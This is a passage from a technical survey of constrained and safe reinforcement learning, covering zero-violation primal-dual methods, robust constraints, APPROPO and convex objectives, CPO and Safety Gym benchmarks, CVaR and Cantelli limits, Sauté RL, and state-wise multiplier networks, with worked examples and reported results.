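A policy within ε of the budget d may still exceed it by ε. One precaution is to train with a stricter budget, d − κ. Spoor and colleagues left open how large κ should be. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) answers this for problems with finitely many states and actions.

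The cost of the precaution follows from the same averaging argument as the zero gap. Let π̄ be a policy that stays below the original budget by a margin ζ. Give it a weight of κ/ζ in a mixture with the best policy for budget d. The mixture costs at most

(1 − κ/ζ) × d + (κ/ζ) × (d − ζ) = d − κ,

so it meets the stricter budget. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the mixture loses at most κ/ζ of return. For the can-collecting robot, with ζ = 0.1, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.09 means putting 10% of the weight on the cautious policy. The return falls from 5.28 to 5.232 cans a day.

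Bai and colleagues choose κ just large enough to absorb the learning error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Their algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best return with no expected violation, whereas the best earlier result needed 1/ε⁵. It learns the occupancy measure directly and averages it over training, so it produces a single policy rather than one drawn at random. In 200 simulations of a queue with limits on service and arrivals, the stricter budget kept the average constraint values within those limits, and rewards were similar to those under the original budget.

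The algorithm needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and action. The designer also has to know the margin ζ in advance, and halving ζ quadruples the number of samples needed. "Zero violation" refers only to the expected cost.

### When the environment is uncertain

The proof of the zero duality gap assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. Designers who do not trust their simulator may require a policy to meet its limits under the worst dynamics in some range. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the gap can then be positive.

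Their example has a home state, where the agent earns 1 per step, and an outpost, where it earns nothing. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave fails with probability p, which is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent always returns home from the outpost. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the constraint requires a discounted total of at least 0.1 visits to the outpost.

The return is lowest when attempts usually succeed, at p = 0.25, because the agent then spends more time away. The number of visits is lowest when attempts usually fail, at p = 0.75. A robust requirement judges each total by its own worst case, so the two totals no longer come from the same occupancy measure, and the averaging step of the proof fails. Ma and colleagues derive formulas for both totals, which give:

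| Probability of trying to leave | Worst-case return | Worst-case visits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 1.727 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The best policy that meets the requirement tries to leave 42% of the time and earns 1.727. At 0.1 visits, a straight line between the first and last rows has a height of 1.755, so the curve of best returns falls below the line there. The Lagrangian value is 1.755, about 0.03 more than the policy earns. The two extreme policies tie at a multiplier of about 2.45, where both score better than the best policy that meets the requirement, so the Lagrangian step would never choose that policy.

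This gap closes if the agent can draw one of the extreme policies at the start of each run. If it draws the policy of always trying to leave 45% of the time, it averages 0.1 visits and a return of 1.755. Under known dynamics, randomising at each step can achieve everything that a draw at the start can, but under uncertain dynamics the draw can be strictly better. Ma and colleagues note that an earlier proof of zero gap for robust problems redefines policies in this way. They object that this changes the problem, since the usual definition has the agent randomise at each step.

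They propose a method without multipliers. It reduces the violation of whichever constraint the policy currently breaks, improves the return when the policy breaks none, and records the best admissible return so far. The method comes close to the best policy, with an error that grows with the range of possible dynamics. A positive gap removes the usual argument that a multiplier method will succeed, but, as Ma and colleagues point out, it does not prove that every such method must fail.

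### Which assumptions fail in deep reinforcement learning

Few applications with neural networks meet all the conditions of these theorems:

| Assumption | In deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Rewards and costs are bounded | Usually true, or easy to arrange by capping them |
| Some policy has room to spare | Unknown before training, and false for a budget of zero |
| The network can imitate any policy | False for the usual bell-shaped action distributions |
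| Training nearly maximises the penalised return for every λ | Unproven, since training can stop at a local optimum |
| Cost estimates are unbiased | Doubtful when they come from a learned critic or short stretches of experience |
| A run can start in any state | False for most robots, and unnecessary for the October 2026 result |
| There are few states, or nearly perfect fixed features | False for agents that learn from images |
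| Deployment has the same dynamics as training | False to some degree for every simulator |

Most of the other assumptions depend on training being near-perfect. Without that, the policy can get stuck over budget while the multiplier keeps rising, even though the duality gap of the underlying problem is zero. Tessler and colleagues had to rule this case out by assumption. The designer would see the same rising multiplier if the budgets contradicted each other or if the network could not represent any policy that met them.

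## Constraints given as a convex set

The methods described so far handle each limit with one cost and one budget, but some requirements do not fit this form. Suppose a robot should divide its time evenly between three rooms, and the designer caps each room's share at 43%. Shares of 43%, 28.5% and 28.5% satisfy the caps, and so do shares of 43%, 43% and 14%, but the second split is twice as far from an even one (0.24 compared with 0.12, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences). The designer wants to limit this distance, which cannot be written as a sum of fixed per-step costs. The same problem arises when an agent should stay close to an expert's overall pattern of behaviour.

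Miryoosefi and colleagues replace the separate costs with a measurement vector z, a list of quantities recorded at each step. A policy π has a vector of expected discounted totals, z̄(π), which must lie in a convex target set C specified by the designer. For the three rooms, z has a 1 for the room the robot is in and a 0 for the others, and C contains every split within 0.12 of an even one. For imitation, C is centred on the expert's totals. Ordinary budgets also fit, since a list of caps defines a convex set with flat sides.

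A closed convex set is the set of points that satisfy a family of budgets, one for each direction its boundary faces. A few budgets are enough if the set has flat sides, but a disc needs infinitely many. Miryoosefi and colleagues' algorithm, APPROPO (approachability-based policy optimization), keeps a single direction λ instead of a list of budgets, and each round it turns λ towards the limits that the agent has been breaking.

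### Approachability

The idea comes from a 1956 result by David Blackwell, which *Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2023) explains clearly. In a repeated two-player game, each round produces a vector of payoffs rather than one number. Suppose that, for every move of the opponent, the first player has a reply that puts the payoff inside a given convex set. If the payoff were a single number, von Neumann's minimax theorem would guarantee one strategy that works against every move. This isn't always true for vectors, but Blackwell proved that the player can adapt from round to round so that the average payoff gets arbitrarily close to the set.

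Approaching a convex set is closely related to regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single choice in hindsight would have earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret shrinks towards zero. Dann and colleagues credit Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan with showing in 2011 that any algorithm for approaching a convex set can be converted into a no-regret algorithm, and vice versa. APPROPO uses a no-regret algorithm to choose λ.

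### The game, step by step

The algorithm is simplest when C is a cone, a set that contains the sum of any two of its points and every non-negative multiple of each. Take a robot that should spend equal time in two rooms, left and right, and measure z̄ in shares of time. The set C is then the line of all points (x, x). (Two budgets could express this requirement, but the steps are the same for a curved set.)

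Write λ·x for the sum of the products of matching entries. The polar cone C° contains every vector λ with λ·x ≤ 0 for all x in C. In the example, it contains the vectors (a, −a), which are at right angles to the line. The distance from any point to C is then a maximum over these directions:

dist(z̄, C) = max of λ·z̄ over all λ in C° of length at most 1.

A robot that always stays in the left room has z̄ = (1, 0), which is 0.71 from the line. The maximising direction is λ = (0.71, −0.71), which gives λ·z̄ = 0.71, equal to the distance.

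Finding a policy close to C is now a game in which one player picks a mixed policy to make λ·z̄ small and the other picks λ to make it large. For a fixed λ, the first player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward −λ·z. Each round of APPROPO has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the reward −λ·z.
2. Run it and average its measurements to get an estimate ẑ of its totals.
3. Compute λ + ηẑ, where η is a step size, subtract the nearest point of C, and shorten the result to length 1 if it is longer.

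The third step keeps λ among the allowed directions. The designer therefore only has to supply a routine that finds the point of C nearest to a given point. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a mixed policy that picks one of the T trained policies uniformly at random.

Suppose the two-room robot starts with λ = (0, 0) and η = 0.2. Every policy gets zero reward in round 1, so suppose the robot stays in the left room. Then λ + ηẑ = (0.2, 0), the nearest point on the line is (0.1, 0.1), and the new λ is (0.1, −0.1). In round 2, the reward per step is −0.1 in the left room and 0.1 in the right room, so the robot stays in the right room. This returns λ to (0, 0), and the cycle repeats. The returned policy stays in the left room in half of the episodes and in the right room in the other half, so its average is (0.5, 0.5).

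When C is the set of costs within their budgets, step 3 reduces to the multiplier update of the Lagrangian method, apart from the cap on length. The main difference is that APPROPO has no separate return to maximise. Instead, the designer includes the reward among the measurements, sets a minimum for it, and can search for the highest minimum the agent can reach.

If the designer only wants to reach C, step 1 doesn't need the best policy. Any mixed policy whose totals lie in C has λ·z̄ ≤ 0 for every allowed λ, so its reward is never negative. Step 1 can therefore stop as soon as it finds a policy with a reward of at least zero. If no such policy exists, the requirement can't be met and the algorithm reports this, whereas with the Lagrangian method the designer only sees the multipliers rise. In practice, the learner may have failed to find a policy that does exist, so Miryoosefi and colleagues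 call such a problem "empirically infeasible".

The algorithm also stores every trained policy with its estimated totals. The reward of a stored policy under a new λ is a simple sum, so the algorithm can often reuse one without any training.

### Sets that are not cones

A disc around an even split is not a cone, because doubling a point in the disc moves it outside. APPROPO handles such sets by giving every point of C an extra coordinate with the constant value κ. The new target is the cone from the origin through this raised copy of C. Each step's measurement gains an entry of (1 − γ)κ, so the discounted sum of this entry is κ for every policy.

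Distances to the cone can be smaller than distances to C, but only slightly. If M is the distance from the origin to the farthest point of C, the distance to C is at most 1 + δ times the distance to the cone, with δ = M²/(2κ²). For M = 1 and κ = 20, the value used in the experiments, δ is 1/800.

### How many rounds the guarantee needs

For a cone, Miryoosefi and colleagues prove that the mixed policy μ̄ satisfies

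dist(z̄(μ̄), C) ≤ D + (B/(1 − γ) + ε₁)/√T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

Here D is the smallest distance any mixed policy can achieve, which is zero if the requirement can be met. B is the largest size of a one-step measurement, ε₀ is how far the inner learner may fall short of the best reward, and ε₁ is the error in the estimated totals.

With B = 1 and γ = 0.99, the middle term is about 100/√T. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a million rounds, each of which may involve training a policy. That target is demanding because discounted totals can be as large as 100. If the totals are expressed as shares of time, the term becomes 1/√T, which falls to 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

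The version of the bound for general sets is looser than necessary because it replaces B with B + κ. With κ = 20, the term becomes 2,100/√T, which takes 441 million rounds to reach 0.1. Applying the theorem for cones directly gives about 102/√T, because the extra coordinate adds only 0.2 to each step's measurement.

Running more rounds does not reduce ε₀ or ε₁. If the inner learner always falls 0.5 short of the best reward, the bound never drops below 0.5. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the inner learner solves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and there is no comparable guarantee for that with neural networks.

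Dann and colleagues improve the dependence on the number of constraints k by measuring the largest single violation instead of the Euclidean distance. Their guarantee grows with the logarithm of k, compared with √k for APPROPO. For 10,000 constraints, these factors are about 9 and 100, ignoring constants.

### The Mars rover experiment

Miryoosefi and colleagues tested APPROPO on a small grid where a rover has to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right without hitting a rock. A random action replaces the chosen one 5% of the time, and an episode ends at a rock, at the goal or after 300 steps. The rover loses a little reward at each step. They imposed these requirements:

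| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Discounted probability of hitting a rock | At most 0.2 |
| Return | At least −0.17 |
| Distance from even visits to the cells in the upper right half | At most 0.12 |

One version of APPROPO had only the first two requirements and used two measurements, while the other had all three requirements and used 66 measurements. The baseline was RCPO, the Lagrangian algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, which maximised the return under the same crash limit. Both versions and RCPO used the same inner learner with the same settings, and the results are averages over 25 runs.

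Both versions of APPROPO met the crash limit and reached a return similar to RCPO's after about 8,000 environment steps, roughly as many as RCPO needed. The version with the third requirement also spread its visits more evenly, which RCPO cannot enforce. The million rounds in the bound are thus a worst case and a poor guide to how many are needed on this problem.

The comparison favours APPROPO in one respect, because Miryoosefi and colleagues set the minimum return slightly below RCPO's final return. They therefore knew in advance that the first two requirements were compatible and roughly how much return to require. A designer with a new task would have to search for a suitable minimum. The researchers describe the experiment as preliminary, and results from a grid this small are weak evidence about robots or language models.

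### From target sets to convex objectives

APPROPO belongs to a family of methods called convex, concave-utility or general-utility reinforcement learning. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) defines the common problem as minimising a convex function f of the occupancy measure ν. APPROPO solves the case where f is the distance from ν to a convex set. Other choices of f give imitation, exploration and the ordinary constrained problem.

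Their general method is again a game between an ordinary learner and a player who sets its rewards. In one version, the reward for each pair of state and action is the downhill slope of f at the average occupancy measure so far:

| Aim | f(ν) | Reward for a pair in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary return | −Σ ν r | r |
| Match an expert's ν_E | Σ (ν − ν_E)² | 2(ν_E − ν) |
| Visit all pairs evenly | Σ ν log ν | −log ν − 1 |

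In the second row, the agent earns a positive reward wherever it has gone less often than the expert. In the third row, it earns a reward of 3.6 for a pair that has taken up 1% of its time and −0.3 for one that has taken up 50%.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that a fixed reward cannot, in general, replace this changing reward, because visiting states evenly can require a random policy, while a deterministic policy can always maximise a fixed reward. Reward is "enough", as their title puts it, only if it keeps changing during training. The policy that solves the problem is again an average over all rounds, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds.

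### Replacing the mixture with one policy

Each rover policy is a network of 8,704 numbers, so storing a new policy in each of a million rounds would mean storing 8.7 billion numbers. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most 67 of these policies can exactly reproduce any average of their 66 measurements, but the algorithm still has to keep the candidates until it has found which ones to mix.

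Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, avoid the mixture by giving a guarantee for the final policy, as Lu and colleagues do for ordinary budgets. They study agents that should explore as evenly as possible while a convex function g(ν) stays at or below zero. Their method trains a single policy to maximise

H(ν) − β max(0, g(ν))²,

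where H is the entropy, which is highest when visits are even, and β is a fixed weight. In each round, the agent runs its current policy, estimates ν from those runs, and converts the slopes of both terms into rewards for an ordinary policy update.

A fixed weight β works better here than on an ordinary cost because the penalty is squared. The penalty affects the policy in the same way as a multiplier equal to 2β times the violation, so its effect grows with the violation. However, a small violation remains, as in proportional control without an integral term. If the right multiplier is 10, then β = 50 leaves a violation of 0.1 and β = 500 leaves 0.01. Too large a weight mainly slows training. On a grid world, raising β from 0.005 to 100 lengthened training from 2,200 to 10,000 epochs.

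Wolf and colleagues compared their method with a tuned primal-dual one. They checked thousands of policies saved late in training, on the grid and on a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright without leaving its permitted stretch of track:

| Share of late policies | Squared penalty | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: violation at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart: violation at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
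| Cart: swing-up sustained for over 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

They also limited how far an agent could depart from a reference policy that always headed for the centre of an arena. With a tight limit, the agent stayed mostly near the centre, and it covered the arena more evenly as they loosened the limit. A designer can thus use one number to set how closely the agent follows an expert.

The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and Wolf and colleagues verify its main assumption only for policies stored as tables. The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ episodes to bring both the final policy's shortfall in entropy and its constraint violation below ε, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many episodes. Wolf and colleagues expect that better analysis can reduce this number.

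*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) gives a guarantee that needs only about 1/ε² episodes, so halving the error ε takes four times as many. The result applies to environments too large for tables if a known set of features describes how states follow one another. There is an additional error that depends on how well the class of policies fits. However, the guarantee is for a mixture of all the policies from training, and constraints enter only as penalties in the objective. A designer who wants a proof for a single policy currently needs more episodes.

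### Requirements that are not convex, or not certain

Some natural requirements cannot be expressed as a convex set. For example, a robot that disturbs people whenever it changes rooms might have to stay in one of two rooms. The shares of time it spends in each room should then be (1, 0) or (0, 1), but the midpoint (0.5, 0.5) is not acceptable, so the set is not convex. Adding the points in between would allow the robot to change rooms constantly. "Stay at least this far from the behaviour of a reckless driver" is also not convex, because it allows everything outside a ball. For a non-convex f, the method of Zahavy and colleagues still gives upper and lower bounds on the best possible value, but the two may differ.

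The set of achievable behaviours can also be non-convex. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, a 2025 paper, considers an agent that does not know which of several environments it is in. The agent must use the same action probabilities in every environment. If two such policies' occupancy measures are averaged within each environment, there may be no single policy that produces all the averages. The usual argument for finding a global optimum therefore fails.

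A designer may also be unsure of the requirement itself, for example because the expert's records are incomplete. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against the worst function f in a range around the designer's estimate. The ordinary constrained problem is a special case in which the range consists of possible multipliers. They tested the approach on safety training for a language model and on exploration. They prove that the algorithm converges to a global optimum for small problems with a known model, where it can optimise the occupancy measure directly. In the general case, they prove only that it approaches a point where no small change helps, which may not be the best policy.

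### Even on average, uneven every time

Like the mixture in the monitoring problem, the two-room robot's mixed policy leaves a room unvisited in every episode, although its average is even. A policy that alternates between the rooms within each episode has the same average and would be much more useful to a building's owner. APPROPO does not favour the alternating policy, because the target set constrains only expected totals.

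Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* that this is a general problem. Convex methods compute f of the average visits, but someone who deploys an agent once gets f of the visits in that one episode. When f is convex, its average over episodes is at least f of the average visits, and can be much larger. The two are equal when f is linear, so the problem affects only nonlinear requirements, such as evenness and closeness to an expert, and not expected return or expected cost.

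If the deployment lasts n episodes and the requirement concerns their combined visits, the possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The problem therefore matters little for an agent that explores to collect training data over thousands of episodes, since its visits need to be even only on average. It matters more for a robot on a single patrol or a trading strategy that runs once, because the requirement has to be met in that one run.

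Mutti and colleagues compared the two objectives on three very small problems. In one, an agent had six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The policy that was optimal on average chose its actions at random, so it sometimes visited the states unevenly. The policy that was optimal for one episode was deterministic and used its record of past states to visit each state exactly twice in every run. In another problem, with twelve steps, the single-episode policy matched an expert's split of one third to two thirds in every run, while the policy optimised for the average sometimes missed it.

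Such an agent needs a memory, which makes the problem harder because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that with discounting, the agent can replace its full history with a running tally of discounted visits without losing anything. Roy and colleagues gave their game characters a similar input, the rate of each event so far.

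Even with the tally, the problem is NP-hard. Santos and colleagues show this with a reduction from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether any subset of a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a target. The agent goes through the numbers one at a time and chooses whether to include each, and f is the squared difference between the sum of the included numbers and the target. Since this f is smooth and convex, the problem remains NP-hard even when f is required to have both properties.

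They therefore plan during deployment, using a tree search that simulates 4,000 possible continuations from the current state and tally before each action. On an icy-lake grid, the average squared distance from an expert's visits in a single episode was 0.02 with the search, compared with 0.05 for the policy optimised on averages. The two tied at 0.05 in a taxi simulation, and the search did better in the other seven comparisons. However, the search requires a simulator of the environment and a tally with an entry for every state-action pair, which is impractical when there are many pairs.

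## Keeping limits in every episode and during training

A budget on expected cost leaves open how the cost spreads over episodes. Suppose a budget allows 20 unsafe contacts per episode on average, and a trained robot runs 100 episodes:

| Episodes | Contacts in each | Total contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 400 |
| 15 | 40 | 600 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 |

The robot averages 18 contacts per episode, so it meets the budget. But one episode in five has more than 20 contacts, and the worst five episodes account for 44% of all contacts.

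A designer may therefore want the finished agent to have no bad episodes, or very few. The designer may also want few violations during training, which matters whenever the agent learns on a real machine. A method can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. For example, an agent that crashed a simulated car thousands of times in training may drive safely afterwards, while an agent that stays within its average budget throughout training may still have a severe episode every day.

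Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. They count every unsafe contact, including those within the budget, because each one carries some risk. They concede that a steady run and one with large swings in cost can have the same rate.

### Limiting the cost of each update

The Lagrangian method raises the penalty after the agent has exceeded the budget, so policies often exceed the budget partway through training. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, a method designed to keep every policy close to the budget.

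Before each update, the algorithm needs to know the cost of a policy that has never run. It estimates this from the current policy π_k, using the cost advantage A_C(s, a), the extra expected cost of taking action a in state s and following π_k afterwards. The estimate for a new policy π is

J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ),

where the states come from π_k and the actions from π. The formula would be exact if the states also came from π. The error arises because a new policy visits different states. If a robot starts turning left at a junction, it may reach a corridor full of hazards that it had rarely entered before, but the estimate still gives that corridor hardly any weight.

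The estimate is reliable only for policies that resemble π_k. CPO therefore confines each update to a trust region, the set of policies whose average divergence from π_k is at most δ. (The divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved.) Within this region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is at most d. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of this policy is at most

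d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the size of the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, in any state.

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400 × ε_C. If ε_C is 0.1, the policy may exceed the budget by 140. But when each step costs 0 or 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound gives no protection. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a trust region almost 20,000 times smaller, and the policy would hardly change with each update. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always stays within the budget if the first policy does, but they do not use it because its steps would be too small.

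The practical algorithm uses linear approximations of the return and the cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It solves the resulting problem with multipliers recomputed at every update, whereas the Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over from one update to the next. It then shortens the step until the estimated return and cost and the divergence are within their limits. If no policy in the trust region seems to meet the budget, it takes a recovery step that lowers the cost and ignores the reward. For an extra margin, Achiam and colleagues add a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

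"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated robots that had to run in a circle without leaving a safe strip, or collect apples and avoid bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. In one task, the Lagrangian agent stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the return.

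### What the benchmarks found

Two years later, Ray and colleagues compared the same kinds of method on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym. They combined the Lagrangian method with PPO and with TRPO, the trust-region algorithm that CPO extends. The table gives averages as percentages of the figures for PPO without a limit:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
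| CPO | 78% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |

CPO kept more than three quarters of the return, but 59% of the excess cost remained. Although CPO was designed to control cost during training, it did worse than the Lagrangian methods even on the cost rate. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it, so the Lagrangian methods clearly won. Safety Gym rearranges the obstacles at the start of each episode, which may make cost estimates noisier. CPO's bound does not account for errors in those estimates.

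Such comparisons also depend on how each method is programmed. For their benchmark, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, gave every method the same underlying algorithm, network size and training procedure. They note that CPO has a worst-case bound on violations and TRPO-Lagrangian has no guarantee, so theory alone would favour CPO. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) compares different programmers' versions of the same methods, using the ratio of average return to average cost:

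| Software | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| SafePO, from the Safety-Gymnasium team | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Safety Starter Agents, OpenAI's code for Safety Gym | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.17 | 0.46 |

CPO's ratio more than triples from the worst version to the best, where it exceeds TRPO-Lagrangian's. Part of the 2019 result may therefore be due to OpenAI's code. However, the ratio doesn't show which method keeps to a limit, because an agent can have a high ratio and still exceed the limit.

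### Limiting the worst episodes

One way to make bad episodes rare is to cap the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds the limit d: P(C > d) ≤ ε. This limits a quantile of the cost, known in finance as the value at risk. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share ε of episodes. For the robot in the first table, the worst 10% consists of five episodes with 160 contacts and five with 40, so the CVaR is 100, while the 90% quantile is 40. If the five worst episodes had 1,600 contacts each, the quantile would still be 40, but the CVaR would rise to 820. Keeping the CVaR within d is a stricter requirement, which also keeps the quantile within d.

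A Lagrangian algorithm needs only a small change to enforce a CVaR limit. It replaces J_C with the average cost of the worst episodes in a batch. But if ε is 2% and a batch has 100 episodes, that average depends on just two of them. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of such an estimate from N episodes is proportional to 1/(εN). A limit on the worst 1% therefore needs twice as many episodes as a limit on the worst 2% for the same precision. Counting the episodes over the limit has a similar drawback, because a safer agent produces fewer of them to learn from.

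Their method, Canary, works from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost, which it can estimate from all the episodes. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance: the probability of exceeding the mean by x or more is at most σ² / (σ² + x²). Setting x = d − μ and requiring this probability to be at most ε gives

μ + σ √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

For ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. This condition is very cautious. The robot in the first table has a standard deviation of about 35 and would meet it only for limits above 262 contacts, although none of its episodes has more than 160.

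Canary adds this condition to a trust-region update like CPO's. Tangri and Calliess compared it with CPO, which here limited the share of episodes over the limit, and with CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method for CVaR limits. The permitted share was 2%, and the figures come from the second half of 30 training runs:

| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
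| Walking on a limited battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| Driving to a goal past hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| Crossing an icy grid | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the fewest episodes over the limit on every task, but also the lowest return of the three methods. On the driving task, CVaR-CPO was equally reliable and had a higher return. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 1,321 on the walking task and 69 on the driving task, so all three methods lost most of the return there.

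In the walking and driving tasks, none of Canary's runs met the Cantelli condition on average. Those that stayed under 2% did so because the condition is much stricter than these cost distributions require. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution would have dangerously underestimated the probability of exceeding the limit, by a factor of 30,000 on the driving task and 2 million on the walking task.

### Making the remaining budget part of the state

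Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within the budget with probability 1. They give the agent one more input, the share z of the budget that remains. It starts at 1, and after each step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c/d) / γ.

In the experiments γ is 1 for costs, so z falls by c/d at each step. Since costs are never negative, an episode stays within budget exactly when z never drops below zero. The agent receives its usual reward until z drops below zero, and a fixed low reward at every step after that. Any standard learning algorithm can train on this modified task without a multiplier.

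With a budget of 20 contacts, a shortcut that may cause five of them can be worth taking at the start of an episode. After 18 contacts, z, the fraction of the budget left, is 0.1 and the same shortcut is a bad choice. An agent that sees only its position cannot tell the two situations apart. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the inputs in a double-pendulum task, the agent left part of the budget unused and did the task much worse. With z as an input, an operator can also change the budget after training by changing z's starting value.

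If the low reward were minus infinity, any optimal policy with a finite return would keep to the budget with probability 1. In practice, the penalty has to be finite. Raising it from 0 to 100 led to fewer outlying episodes in the pendulum task, but some returned at penalties of 10,000 and more, probably for numerical reasons.

Sootla and colleagues also tested the method on Car Goal, in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal next to an unsafe area. PID-Lagrangian is the Lagrangian method with the PID multiplier update. These costs and returns come from training:

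| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian with CVaR | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté removed nearly all of the cost and earned about 3% less than CPO. The setup favoured Sauté, though, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget at the average cost of the agent with no limit, which is about 20 here. CPO and PID-Lagrangian only had to keep the average below that figure, so they had almost nothing to correct. An average limit permits their costly episodes, so these don't show that either algorithm failed at its own task. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté's settings for this environment but left CPO at its defaults.

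Even Sauté did not keep every episode within budget. Its 99% cost quantile is zero, so at most 1% of episodes had any cost. For the mean cost to be 0.22, those episodes must have averaged at least 22, which is over the budget. In separate tests of the trained policies, a few episodes also broke the limit, and in a few others the agent gave up much of its reward to stay safe.

The method does not limit violations during training, as Sootla and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent learns to stay within its budget by exceeding it and receiving the low reward. They have also not tested the method with several constraints at once, each of which would add an input.

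### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier works poorly for limits that apply at every moment, such as "never enter this area", because it gives violations the same weight everywhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes an agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough near hazards. They require F(s), the discounted number of future violations, to be zero from every possible starting state s, and they give each state its own multiplier λ(s). A continuous environment has infinitely many states, so a neural network computes λ(s). The Lagrangian becomes J_R minus the average of λ(s)F(s).

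Earlier networks of this kind were unstable to train. λ(s) lags behind the policy, as a single multiplier does. With a network, raising λ at a hazard also raises it in similar states nearby that are safe. Once the agent has learned to avoid the hazard, little new data comes from there, and the network can stop outputting the high λ that kept the agent away.

The size of the steps is also wrong. The standard rule should raise λ(s) by ηF(s), but the algorithm can only adjust the network's weights. For example, a network with one weight w and one input x computes λ(s) = w × x(s). A gradient step adds ηF(s)x(s) to w, so λ(s) changes by ηF(s)x(s)². The same violation therefore moves the multiplier 16 times as far where x is 2 as where x is 0.5.

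Zhang and colleagues instead calculate the value that each multiplier should have after the update,

max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s)),

and fit the network to these targets, as one would fit it to labelled data. They also subtract a squared penalty on violations from the policy's objective, as in the augmented Lagrangian methods for ordinary budgets. With this penalty, the policy responds to a violation as if its multiplier were already λ(s) + ρF(s). If λ(s) is 2, F(s) is 0.3 and ρ is 5, the effective weight is 3.5 straight away, and it falls back towards 2 as soon as the violation shrinks.

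On eight simulated tasks, with five runs each, the method had the best overall combination of return and cost. The older multiplier network and the ordinary Lagrangian method oscillated strongly. PID control and a squared penalty with a single multiplier reduced the oscillations, but often lowered return. When Zhang and colleagues kept the squared penalty but went back to gradient steps for the network, the oscillations increased again. The trained multipliers around an obstacle were larger at higher speeds, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more room to brake.

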